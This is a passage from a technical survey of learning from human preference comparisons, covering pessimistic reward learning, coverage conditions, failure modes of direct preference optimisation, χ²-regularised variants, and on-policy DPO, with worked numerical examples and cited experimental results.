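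A held-out test would be unlikely to reveal this, because U is so rare that its wrong reward lowers the model's accuracy on fresh pairs from the reference policy by less than 0.2 percentage points. A developer who evaluates the reward model only on held-out comparisons could barely distinguish a model that leads to a good policy from one that leads to a disastrous policy.

### Pessimism relative to a baseline

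The remedy is again to rank policies by a lower confidence bound, but comparisons complicate the bound. They measure only differences in reward, so no amount of data gives a lower bound on the reward of a single response. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference vector v from the features. Let φ_π be the average features of a policy's responses, and let f be the bound on the error of θ̂. The pessimistic learner chooses the policy that maximises

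θ̂ · (φ_π − v) − f × ‖φ_π − v‖_{Σ⁻¹}.

The norm in the penalty uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, so it is large when φ_π differs from v in a direction along which the compared responses rarely differed. Zhu and colleagues suggest taking v to be the most common feature vector in the data. A poor choice of v can make the bound useless. If two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), for example, comparisons between them reveal only the second weight. With v = 0, both responses get an unlimited penalty because the first weight is unknown, even though it does not affect which response is better. Setting v = (1, 0) cancels the first feature and makes both penalties finite.

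In the problem with four actions, set v = 0, the feature vector of action 3. Action 2 differs from it in the direction that raters compared once, so the norm of the difference is √n. Since f shrinks like 1/√n, action 2's penalty stays constant as n grows and exceeds the inflated estimate of 1.36. Action 4's penalty is about f, which goes to zero. While f is above roughly 0.1, the learner chooses action 3, whose reward is 0.1 below that of action 4, the best action. It then switches to action 4. Although no rater compared action 4 with anything, the data cover it because its features differ from those of action 3 exactly as action 1's differ from action 2's.

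The loss of the pessimistic policy is at most of order f × ‖φ_π* − v‖_{Σ⁻¹}, where π* here is the policy with the highest reward. As with recorded rewards, the data need to cover only the best policy well. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to general reward models and to trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions. Its learner keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed slack of the maximum. For each policy, it finds the reward function in this set under which the policy does worst relative to a baseline policy, then chooses the policy with the best worst case. In the example where U has beaten H once, a slack of 4 keeps reward functions that score U almost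 4 below H, because these still give U's win a probability of about 2 per cent. That single win therefore gives the learner no reason to favour U.

Zhan and colleagues define coverage relative to the same baseline. For a candidate reward r and two trajectories a and b, let

D_r(a,b) = [r*(a) − r*(b)] − [r(a) − r(b)]

be the error in the predicted difference. Their coefficient is the largest value, over all r in the class, of

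(average of D_r when a comes from the target policy and b from the baseline) / √(average of D_r² over the compared pairs),

or zero if this is negative. The loss relative to the target policy is at most proportional to this coefficient and shrinks like 1/√n. If the baseline is the policy that generated the second member of each pair, the coefficient is at most the square root of the usual concentrability coefficient. For the intended policy in the example, that is √1.34 ≈ 1.16, even though the data contain almost nothing about U.

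When the target is the baseline, the coefficient is zero. So if the confidence set contains the true reward, the learned policy is at least as good as the baseline, no matter how little data there is. The greedy method has no such guarantee, and in the example its policy has an average reward of −0.86, compared with 0.60 for the reference policy.

Finding the worst reward function for every policy is computationally hard, so Zhan and colleagues suggest an approximation. Zhu and colleagues argue that the penalty developers already use for moving away from the reference policy has a similar purpose. But the policy that produces U 60 per cent of the time came from an objective that included this penalty. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove a comparable failure for several methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. A single comparison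 that a poor response wins by chance can be enough to cause it.

### Labels for whole trajectories

When rewards are recorded at every step, the data only need to cover each step of the target policy. Zhan and colleagues show that this may not be enough when raters compare whole trajectories. For example, a treatment might have two steps, each using drug A or drug B, and the record might contain only the sequences AB and BA, equally often. Each drug appears at each step in half of the record, so the step-level coefficient is 2. Each use of A could be worth 1 and each use of B nothing, or the reverse. In both cases AB and BA have a total reward of 1, so raters are equally likely to prefer either one.

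The best sequence is AA in the first world and BB in the second, each with a reward of 2. Every sequence's rewards in the two worlds add up to 2, so any policy falls at least 1 short of the best reward in one of them, and more comparisons can't change this. If the hospital had recorded a reward after each step, a few patients would have been enough to tell which world is the real one. The record does not cover the best policy at the level of trajectories, since neither AA nor BB ever occurs.

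*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes this result to mean that offline learning from preferences requires trajectory-level coverage. That would be a severe requirement, because if the recorded actions are chosen by 20 coin tosses and the target policy always takes the same action, the trajectory-level coefficient is about a million.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) proves that step-level coverage is often enough. With one label per trajectory, their pessimistic method needs on the order of H⁴C/ε² trajectories to reduce the loss to ε, where H is the number of steps and C is the step-level coefficient. In the example with 20 coin tosses, C is 2 rather than a million. They show that replacing rewards at every step with one label increases the number of trajectories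 needed by a factor of H, and that no method can avoid this. The result also holds for comparisons, up to constants that depend on the preference model.

The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the record. Ren and Xie assume that a policy generated it by choosing each action based only on the current step and state. Such a policy can't produce only AB and BA. If it gives each drug half the time at each step, AA and BB will each make up a quarter of the record, and comparing AA with AB reveals what the second step contributes. Zhan and colleagues' counterexample requires a doctor who remembers the first drug and always switches. The choices at different steps must therefore vary independently enough for the learner to separate their effects. Ren and Xie also need a sufficiently rich class of value functions that satisfies Bellman completeness.

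Their positive result also depends on the total reward being the sum of the rewards at each step. If a trajectory is worth 1 only when every step succeeds, as in a proof that one error invalidates, any learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even with constant step-level coverage. A failed trajectory contains almost no information about which step went wrong, and successful ones may be extremely rare.

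Raters can instead compare single actions. Zhan and colleagues analyse a setting where raters compare two actions in the same state by the total reward that would follow if the learner acted optimally afterwards. The data then need to cover state-action pairs rather than trajectories. However, the raters have to know what optimal behaviour would achieve, which is difficult if nobody yet knows the best policy.

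### When more comparisons remove the error

If the source of the pairs stays fixed and every relevant difference has some chance of appearing in it, more comparisons eventually correct the estimate. In the example, once U has lost a comparison, its estimated reward drops to a moderate value. With one win and one loss against H, U would get the same reward as H, and the optimised policy would produce it 0.13 per cent of the time. After 500 pairs, the chance that U has not yet lost is about 40 per cent, mostly because it has not appeared at all. After 5,000 pairs, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000.

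Collecting more comparisons can make the optimised policy worse before making it better. This can happen if we replace U with 1,000 different bad responses, each with a reference probability of one in a million, and the learner gives each response a reward of 0 until a rater compares it. After 500 pairs, raters have seen about one of these bad responses, and the optimised policy rarely produces any of them. After 500,000 pairs, each has appeared about once, and about 29 have won every comparison. Those 29 have estimated rewards at the cap and together make up about 4 per cent of the policy's output. After 5 million pairs, nearly all the bad responses have lost at least once, and the problem has almost disappeared. A real reward model generalises between similar responses, which can reduce this effect or make it worse.

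More comparisons from the same source do not help if the source never varies the feature in question, as with the long accurate responses, or if it varies two features only in ways that cancel out, as with AB and BA. In the four-action problem, by contrast, the source changes as n grows, because raters compare actions 2 and 3 only once, however large the data set. If they had compared these two actions in 1 per cent of pairs, the greedy policy would have been right with enough data.

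The theory is less complete for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear reward models contains a term that remains even with unlimited data. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes this term under certain conditions. The main one is that any small change in the network's parameters must alter the predicted reward difference for at least one compared pair. This requires at least as many pairs as parameters, so a reward model with billions of parameters won't satisfy it in practice.

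Learning a good policy may not require recovering all the parameters, though. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear reward when only a limited set of prompts is available for training. If the features of the responses to these prompts don't span the whole space, the learner can't recover θ*. The policy's loss still falls like 1/√n, provided that the part of any response's features outside the covered space shrinks as prompts are added. In this setting, a direction the data leave undetermined is harmless if responses hardly vary along it. The learner observes true rewards rather than comparisons, so the theorem doesn't cover the errors in U's estimated reward.

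When an uncovered direction does matter, the company needs raters to compare different pairs. Zhu and colleagues note that it can use the covariance matrix Σ to choose them, by having raters next compare the two responses whose feature difference is largest in the Σ⁻¹ norm. The existing comparisons are least informative about that difference.

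## Direct preference optimisation on a fixed set of comparisons

A company that has collected its comparisons can also train the policy on them directly, without a reward model. The standard method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO needs no second network and no samples from the policy during training. Its guarantee requires much better coverage than the two-stage method's, although many researchers took DPO to be a form of that method that needs less compute.

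### The policy as its own reward model

DPO uses the formula for the intended policy in reverse. If a policy π is optimal for some reward r, then π = π_ref e^(r/β)/Z, and solving for r gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Every policy therefore has an *implicit reward*. The term β log Z(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that response a beats response b becomes

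σ(β log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − β log(π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x))),

and DPO chooses the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable. In the example with the honest response H, the flattering response S and the bad response U, the intended policy at β = 1 raises H from 0.6 to 0.803 and lowers S from 0.399 to 0.197. The logarithms of the two ratios are 0.29 and −0.71. They differ by 1, which is the true difference in reward.

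This is only a change of variables, so under ideal conditions the two methods arrive at the same policy if DPO searches exactly those policies that are optimal for some reward the reward model could represent. But Song and colleagues point out that the usual claim of equivalence assumes the implicit reward is correct for every response, while training can at best make it correct on average over the data.

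The two methods also differ in practice in the range of rewards they can represent. Developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's output, which keeps it bounded. The implicit reward of a neural network policy is unbounded, because the network can give substantial probability to a response that π_ref almost never produces.

### Probability on responses that nobody compared

Suppose a company has unlimited comparisons of H with S and none that involve U. DPO's training objective then depends on the policy only through the ratio of H to S, and its optimum sets this ratio at 4.09. Nothing in the objective restricts the probability of U. All the policies below fit the data equally well:

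| Probability of U | Probability of H | Probability of S | True score J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00007 | 0.803 | 0.197 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.723 | 0.177 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.402 | 0.098 | −3.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.080 | 0.020 | −7.62 |

More comparisons of H with S would make the ratio more precise, but the starting point and the details of training would still determine U's share.

The KL penalty does not prevent this, even though DPO's formula contains both β and π_ref. The penalty in J is an average over the policy's own responses, so computing it requires sampling from the policy, which DPO never does. DPO evaluates the ratio π/π_ref only on responses in the data, where a policy that produces U half the time looks no worse than the intended one.

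Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail even under a more favourable assumption. They assume that the implicit reward, including its constant, differs from the true reward by an average squared error of at most ε on the reference policy's responses. Comparisons alone cannot guarantee this, because they do not determine the constant.

Their counterexample has three responses, and π_ref produces only the first two. The intended policy therefore never produces the third. Now consider a policy whose implicit reward is √ε too low for both covered responses. Its average squared error is exactly ε, as the assumption allows. But lowering β log(π/π_ref) by √ε multiplies a response's probability by e^(−√ε/β). The two covered responses together now have probability e^(−√ε/β), and the third gets the rest:

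π(third response) = 1 − e^(−√ε/β).

With ε = 0.01, the typical error in the reward is 0.1. At β = 1 the third response gets about 10 per cent of the probability, and at β = 0.1 it gets 63 per cent. Cutting the typical error to 0.01 reduces these shares to 1 and 10 per cent. Because π_ref never produces the third response, any positive share makes the KL divergence infinite and J = −∞. A real language model gives every response some probability, so its scores would be finite, as in the table.

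The same failure affects *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), a related method that fits the log-ratio between two responses to a fixed target with squared error. Song and colleagues show that even minimising IPO's objective exactly on unlimited data determines only the ratio between the two covered responses. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that both DPO and the two-stage method need comparisons that cover all prompts and responses uniformly, which is extremely hard because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length.

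These constructions prove that bad policies can fit the data, but not that training will produce them. Whether it does depends partly on how the network generalises between responses.

### When probability should move to unseen responses

Researchers have often observed that DPO lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses in its data, so the probability of some other responses must rise. This can be the right outcome, even though it looks like the failure in the counterexample. If both responses in every pair are mediocre and the comparisons show which features raters like, a good learner should move probability to an unseen response that has more of those features.

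Song and colleagues test this in a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 numerical features, whose weighted sum is the true reward. They generate 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, which don't include the best one. Both DPO and the two-stage method lower the average probability of the preferred responses and raise that of the unseen best response. The 50 compared responses vary along all 16 features, so the data also determine the rewards of the other 50.

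The next version removes the shared features and uses 500 unrelated responses with random rewards between −10 and 10. The comparisons involve only the first half. DPO again moves probability to unseen responses, although the data contain no information about which of them are good. A developer who sees the probability of preferred responses fall therefore can't conclude that training has failed. The outcome depends on whether the comparisons determine the rewards of the responses that gain probability, and this may not be clear from the training data alone.

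### Global coverage and coverage near the reference policy

Global coverage, which keeps every density ratio π/π_ref below some constant C_glo, is enough to rule out the counterexample. The DPO policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so the two-term inequality for a wrong reward applies to it. Song and colleagues conclude that

J(π*) − J(π_DPO) is at most of order C_glo √ε.

The bound is of little use for language models because C_glo is very large. A policy that always gives the same response has a ratio of 1/π_ref for that response, so C_glo is at least the number of possible responses. That number is about 10²⁴⁹ for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 53 tokens, the limit in the summarisation experiments below.

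The two-stage method can manage with less. Suppose the reward model's output always lies between −R′ and R′. The optimised policy is π̂ = π_ref e^(r̂/β)/Z, so its KL divergence from π_ref is E_π̂[r̂]/β − log Z. Jensen's inequality gives log Z ≥ E_π_ref[r̂]/β, and therefore

KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) ≤ (E_π̂[r̂] − E_π_ref[r̂])/β ≤ 2R′/β.

The data then have to cover only the policies within this KL divergence of the reference policy, which is called coverage in a *KL ball*. If C_KL is the largest density ratio among these policies, the two-stage method's loss is at most of order C_KL √ε. C_KL can't exceed C_glo, because it is the maximum over fewer policies, and it may be much smaller.

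In the H–S–U example, suppose the reward model can only return values between −2 and 1, the true range. If no rater has seen U, the model may still give it the maximum of 1. At β = 1, the optimised policy would then produce U 0.13 per cent of the time, whereas DPO's objective allows any share. Neither method has data on U, so the difference comes entirely from the limit on the reward. With a loose limit, the two-stage method fails too. In the previous section, U made up 59 per cent of the output when the limit was 8. Song and colleagues concede that both methods would fail on their counterexample if the learned reward of the third response could grow without bound.

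Density ratios can be enormous even within a KL ball, because the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over the policy's responses. Suppose a policy produces one response 5 per cent of the time and otherwise follows the reference policy. If the reference policy produces that response once in 26 billion samples, the ratio is about 1.3 billion, but the KL divergence is only 1. Song and colleagues note that, in general, a KL divergence of κ allows a ratio of around e^(κ/π(y)). Their bound is therefore never infinite, but they have to assume separately that C_KL is reasonably small.

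### Adding samples from the policy

If DPO fails because it never samples from the policy, sampling from it is a natural repair. Song and colleagues first consider restricting DPO to policies whose KL divergence from π_ref is at most 2R′/β, which would give it the same guarantee as the two-stage method. Nobody can enforce this limit on a real network, so they replace it with a penalty. Their *hybrid preference optimisation* (HyPO) trains on the comparisons as DPO does, but also draws responses from the current policy, which need no labels, to estimate and reduce its KL divergence.

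They compared the two methods in 2024 on summaries of Reddit posts, with small Pythia language models. GPT-4 judged the summaries for 600 posts, and each result is an average over three training runs.

| Model size | Method | Win rate (standard deviation) | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 27.1 |
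| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 49.0 |

The drop in KL is large and is what the theory predicts. The gain in quality is less certain, especially for the smaller model, where the difference of four points is less than twice the standard deviation of either method. When Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes over the data instead of one, HyPO also drifted less from the reference policy than DPO. However, HyPO took four to five hours to train on summaries, compared with one to two for DPO.

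They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to single instructions and corrects for length, HyPO's win rate was 30.7 per cent and DPO's was 28.4 per cent. But the HyPO run also included a penalty on long answers, so these results don't isolate the effect of the KL term.

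HyPO's win rates on summaries were still below those other researchers had reported for the full two-stage method. Song and colleagues take this to mean that their theory does not capture every advantage of that method. They suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than an implicit reward.

### A penalty that grows with the density ratio

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that when a policy gets worse during training, the cause is often that the algorithm uses the comparisons badly rather than that the comparisons lack the necessary information. In those cases, they argue, a stronger penalty can fix the problem without new data.

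They measure coverage by the average density ratio,

C^π = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

Subtracting 1 from C^π gives the *χ² divergence* (chi-squared divergence) between π and π_ref. The χ² divergence depends on the ratio π/π_ref, while the KL divergence depends on its logarithm. For the policy that produces a one-in-26-billion response 5 per cent of the time, the KL divergence is 1 and C^π is about 64 million.

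A penalty on C^π leads to pessimism, as a short calculation shows. Let the learned reward r̂ have an average squared error ε on the reference policy's responses, ignoring any constant. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in the average reward of any policy π is at most √(C^π ε), which in turn is at most

βC^π/2 + ε/(2β).

So if we subtract βC^π/2 from a policy's estimated reward, the result exceeds its true reward by at most ε/(2β), which is the same for every policy. A learner that maximises this penalised estimate therefore chooses the policy with the highest lower bound on true reward. Its shortfall in true reward relative to any comparison policy π is at most βC^π + ε/β, and setting β = √(ε/C^π) reduces this to 2√(C^π ε). The only coverage term in the bound is that of the comparison policy. The same calculation fails for the KL divergence because a small squared error and a small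 KL divergence do not together limit the average error under π.

To apply this to DPO, Huang and colleagues have to express the reward in terms of the policy again. Let z = π/π_ref. With a KL penalty, the implicit reward is β log z plus a constant. A penalty of half the χ² divergence would replace log z with z. But this penalty on its own can set the probability of a low-reward response to exactly zero, after which the policy no longer reveals that response's reward. Adding the KL penalty keeps every probability positive and gives

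r = β(z + log z) + constant.

*χ²-preference optimisation* (χPO) replaces log z in DPO with z + log z, a one-line change to the code. Huang and colleagues prove that χPO keeps the pessimism of the two-stage version, so its guarantee depends on the coverage of a single comparison policy. Because the reference policy covers itself, the guarantee also implies that the learned policy is never much worse than the reference policy.

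In the case where U beat H by chance and its estimated reward rose to 8, the mixed penalty at β = 1 cuts U's share from 59 per cent to 0.65 per cent. The policy then produces H 71 per cent of the time and S 28 per cent, and its average true reward rises from −0.86 to 0.70. Under this penalty, U could reach 59 per cent only if its estimated reward exceeded H's by nearly 600. However, U's share would also be 0.65 per cent if its true reward were 8. The method treats a bad response that won by chance the same way as a rare excellent one, so it misses much of the possible gain from rare responses unless there are enough data to justify a smaller β.

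A simpler proposal, DPO+SFT, adds ordinary supervised training on the reference policy's responses. This fixes the example in which nobody compared U, because the supervised term trains on H and S, and any probability that goes to U lowers theirs. But Huang and colleagues show that DPO+SFT does not in general achieve a guarantee based on single-policy coverage. Earlier proofs that it does assumed a convex set of policies, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the set is also in the set, which is unrealistic for language models.

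The supervised term amounts to a *forward* KL penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference policy's responses. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* that this penalty stays finite when a policy produces responses that π_ref never does. If regularisation is weak enough, the data may therefore fail to identify the best policy, unless the learner considers only responses that π_ref can produce or can infer the missing rewards from other responses.

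### Why the KL penalty can speed up learning

Song and colleagues conjecture that the two-stage method can't have a meaningful guarantee under single-policy coverage alone, because a KL penalty still allows exponentially large density ratios. A 2025 theorem seems to contradict this. It shows that a learner with a KL penalty and no pessimism can succeed, and that the amount of data it needs grows more slowly as the target loss shrinks than the earlier bounds suggest.

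The faster rate comes from the curvature of J. Let Δ = r̂ − r* be the error in the reward, and let π_t be the optimal policy for the reward r* + tΔ, so that π_0 is the intended policy and π_1 is the learned one. Since the loss equals β KL(π̂ ‖ π*), differentiating log Z gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = (1/β) ∫₀¹ t Var_π_t(Δ) dt.

The loss is therefore at most 1/(2β) times the largest variance of the error along the path from π* to π̂. This variance is quadratic in the error, and the average squared error falls like 1/n with n comparisons. As long as the data cover the policies on the path, the loss also falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

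Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, obtain the necessary coverage from the limits on the reward. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy on the path has density ratios between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β). Data that cover the reference policy therefore cover the whole path, up to an exponential factor. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they prove that the greedy two-stage method has a loss of at most ℓ, with probability 1 − δ, once the number of comparisons reaches

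(6/β) × e^(2/β + 1) × C × log(N/δ)/ℓ,

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and C measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference policy. Wu and colleagues call this single-policy coverage, but the single policy is π_ref and not π*. If the pairs come from π_ref, C is 1. The factor before C is then about 120 at β = 1, but 80 billion at β = 0.1.

Pessimism removes the exponential factor from the coverage requirement. If r̂ never exceeds r*, every error Δ is zero or negative. Moving along the path from π* to π̂ lowers the estimated reward of the responses with the largest errors, so policies further along the path produce them less often. This makes the average squared error largest at π*, so the data need to cover only π*. In the H–S–U example, overrating U by 8 caused a loss of 1.15 at β = 1, while underrating it by 8 causes a loss of at most 0.5 × 64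 × 0.00007 ≈ 0.002.

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses pessimism in this way to prove the first 1/n rate under single-policy coverage. The main analysis assumes that the learner observes noisy rewards, and the paper extends it to Bradley–Terry comparisons. The paper also proves that no method can avoid a factor of C*, the largest density ratio for π*.

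*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) establishes almost exactly how much data is needed when there are S prompts with A possible responses each and the learner observes rewards. The loss falls like 1/√n, as it would without a KL penalty, until it reaches about β, and then falls like 1/n. A designer who chooses a very small β to approximate plain reward maximisation may therefore never have enough data to reach the faster rate.

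The table shows how much data each method needs for a loss of ℓ, without constants and logarithms.

| Result | Feedback and method | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Comparisons, greedy | e^(2/β)/(βℓ) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Observed rewards, pessimistic | D²/(βℓ) |
| Ji and colleagues | Observed rewards, pessimistic, S prompts with A responses | SAC*/(βℓ) if ℓ is below about β, otherwise SAC*/ℓ² |
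| Zhao and colleagues | Observed rewards, greedy, strongly convex penalty | 1/(αβℓ) |

D² measures how precisely data from π_ref determine the rewards of the responses that π* produces. With rewards between 0 and 1, C* can't exceed e^(1/β), so the pessimistic guarantee may also contain an exponentially large number, but only when π* relies on responses that are very rare under π_ref. The greedy guarantee contains the exponential factor even when π* is almost identical to π_ref.

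The last row of the table contains no coverage coefficient because a strongly convex penalty changes the intended policy, keeping it close enough to the data that coverage is never a problem. A penalty is strongly convex if its curvature never falls below some α > 0, which is true of the χ² penalty but not of KL. With a penalty of half the χ² divergence and rewards between 0 and 1, no optimal policy can make a response more than 1 + 1/β times as likely as π_ref does. At β = 0.1 that limit is 11 times, compared with 22,000 for KL.

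### Is the exponential factor real?

Some exponential dependence is unavoidable for the greedy method, so a better proof could not entirely remove the exponential factor from Wu and colleagues' bound. A small example shows this. One prompt has two possible responses: G, with a true reward of 0.5, and B, with a true reward of 0. The learner knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. π_ref produces B with probability e^(−1/β), which at β = 0.1 is about once in 22,000 samples. The intended policy almost always produces G, so its coverage is nearly perfect, with C* ≈ 1.

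Suppose raters see 11,000 pairs from π_ref. B will appear about once, and there is a 17 per cent chance that it appears and wins every comparison with G. If that happens, the maximum-likelihood estimate gives B the highest possible reward, 1, and G the lowest, 0. The optimised policy then multiplies the odds of B against G by e¹⁰, which exactly offsets B's rarity under π_ref, so it produces B half the time. Its loss is 0.68, which exceeds the full difference in reward between G and B because it includes the KL penalty. At β = 0.05, the risk is still 17 per cent after 240 million pairs. A pessimistic learner that takes G as its baseline would not favour B on the evidence of one win.

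So Song and colleagues' conjecture and Wu and colleagues' theorem are compatible. For a fixed β and bounded rewards, the greedy method converges to π*, provided the pairs come from π_ref. But its guarantee can't depend only on the coverage of π* and a moderate power of 1/β, because in this example the data needed grow like e^(1/β) while C* stays at 1. Wu and colleagues' simulations, in which greedy learning does almost as well as more careful exploration, use β = 1, where e^(1/β) is only 2.7, so they don't test this dependence.

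A similar tension arises when preferences can contain cycles, which no reward can explain. The goal is then a policy that no other policy beats. Wu and colleagues' version adds a KL penalty for both sides. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage cannot be enough for this goal, while Wu and colleagues prove a 1/n rate under what they call single-policy coverage, by which they again mean coverage of π_ref. Their bound now contains a factor of e^(8/β), which is about 10³⁵ at β = 0.1, so the theorem establishes convergence but does not suggest that a realistic data set would be large enough.

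The greedy guarantee would also apply to DPO if its policies were limited to those with implicit rewards between 0 and 1, because DPO and the two-stage method would then compute the same policy. Standard DPO has no such limit, so more comparisons will correct U's share only if some of them involve U.

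## Collecting comparisons on the learner's own outputs

If a company can ask raters for new comparisons, a policy that has shifted towards a bad response soon produces the data needed to correct it. In an earlier case, the bad response U beat the honest response H by chance and came to make up 59 per cent of the policy's output. Of 100 new pairs from that policy, about 39 compare U with H, and U loses about 37 of these. The reference policy almost never produces U, so it took about 5,000 of its pairs to be nearly sure that U had lost even once.

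Underrating, by contrast, can last, because the policy produces an underrated response less often and raters then see it less often. Overrating is the more dangerous error with a fixed data set, but when the learner collects its own data, overrating mostly corrects itself and underrating becomes the main risk.

### On-policy DPO

Data are *on-policy* if they come from the policy being trained. Kim and colleagues analyse the simplest way to use such data with DPO. The first policy is π_ref. In each round, the learner draws n prompts and samples two responses to each from its current policy, and raters choose the better response. The learner then fits the next policy to these n comparisons alone, using the ordinary DPO objective with π_ref still as the reference policy.

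Suppose a prompt has a rare good response G and a common response F. The reference policy produces G once in 1,000 samples. G's reward is 0.69 higher than F's, so raters prefer G two times in three, and at β = 0.1 the intended policy produces G half the time. Only pairs containing both G and F are informative. The table shows the results for a learner that labels 10,000 pairs per round. The ranges are one standard error either way, and each round starts from the low end of the previous range.

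| Round | G's share when sampling | Pairs of G with F | Likely range of G's share after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 20 | 0.9–99% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 170 | 17–83% |
| 3 | 17% | 2,800 | 40–60% |
| 4 | 40% | 4,800 | 42–58% |

The first update is very imprecise, but it makes G common enough that the second batch contains over eight times as many informative pairs. If the company had instead drawn all 40,000 pairs from the reference policy, only 80 would have been informative, and the range would still be 9–91 per cent. Matching the fourth round this way would take about 2.4 million pairs.

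### Why each batch improves the next

Kim and colleagues prove this for *linear softmax* policies, which have the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(θ · φ(x,y)),

where φ is a list of d known features. The intended policy has weights θ*, and θ* · φ equals the true reward divided by β, up to a constant for each prompt. Comparisons reveal θ* only through differences in features, so the relevant measure of coverage is how much the features vary. Let V(π) be the covariance matrix of the features of π's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is the smallest C for which

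V(π*) ≤ C · V(π),

meaning that in no direction do the intended policy's features vary more than C times as much as π's. In the example, the variance of "is the response G?" is 0.25 under π* and 0.001 under π_ref, so C is about 250. The largest density ratio is about 500, and C can never exceed it.

Now let C(r) be the worst coefficient of any policy whose weights lie within distance r of θ*. It is 1 at r = 0 and at most e^(2r). If the current policy is at distance r_k, then with high probability the next is at distance r_{k+1} or less, where

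r_{k+1}² = A · C(r_k)/n.

The factor A combines the number of features, the range of rewards and some logarithms. A smaller distance improves coverage, which makes the distance smaller still in the next round. If n is large enough for the first update to bring the policy closer to π*, the distance shrinks by at least a constant factor each round until C(r) is close to 1. After that, the remaining distance comes only from noise in the labels, and the policy's KL divergence from π* is of order R²/n, where R is the maximum length of θ.

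A learner restricted to pairs from π_ref can't do this. Kim and colleagues prove that, for any such method, the worst-case KL divergence is at least of order C/n, where C = C(R), once n is large enough that C/n is below 1/d². With fewer comparisons, their lower bound is of order 1/d². In their hard case, the intended policy spreads its probability almost evenly over the responses, while the starting model nearly always gives the same one. If another model wrote the responses, its coverage replaces that of π_ref in the bound.

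On-policy learning can need far fewer comparisons than offline learning. Take C = 1,000 and a target distance from θ* of ε = 0.01, and ignore constants. An offline learner needs C/ε² = 10 million comparisons. The headline figure for on-policy DPO is C ln(1/ε), or about 4,600, but this counts only the comparisons needed to overcome poor coverage. The full requirement is the larger of C ln(R/ε) and R²/ε², up to logarithms. Because C(R) is at most e^(2R), a coefficient of 1,000 requires R to be at least 3.45, which makes R²/ε² at least 119,000. On-policy DPO therefore needs at most about 80 times fewer comparisons than the offline learner, not the 2,000 times fewer that the headline figure implies. Both learners need on the order of 1/ε² comparisons because the labels are noisy. Poor coverage multiplies that number offline, whereas on-policy it mainly adds comparisons at the start.

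The analysis also suggests that the company should buy many labels in the first rounds, when coverage is poor, and many in the last, when precision matters, with smaller batches in between. The batch size needed to shrink the distance by a given factor is proportional to C(r)/r². If C(r) = e^(2r), this ratio is about 880 at r = 5, 7 at r = 1 and 10,000 at r = 0.01.

### Assumptions and experiments

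For the theorem to hold, raters must follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and some θ within the limit R must represent the intended policy. The features must vary in every direction under π*, and C(r) must not have an unusual shape. Kim and colleagues also assume bounded rewards, since otherwise an extra factor grows exponentially with the reward range. Even with bounded rewards, the constant in the theorem is about 2,800 before accounting for its dependence on the number of features, so the theorem can be used to compare rates but not to set a labelling budget.

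In their first experiment, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts and a larger reward model labelled pairs of summaries. On average across five runs, on-policy DPO improved over five rounds. Offline DPO, trained for five passes over the first round's pairs, got worse after the first pass. But the on-policy learner received new labels in every round, so it had five times as many in total. The experiment therefore shows that collecting new labels works better than reusing old ones, a weaker claim than the theorem's, which compares learners with equal numbers of labels.

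The second experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat and measured its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. The starting model's win rate was 32.0 per cent. On-policy DPO raised it to 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 per cent after one, two and three rounds, while offline DPO reached 41.3 per cent after three passes. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, offline DPO scored higher, with 57.2 against 55.5 for on-policy DPO.

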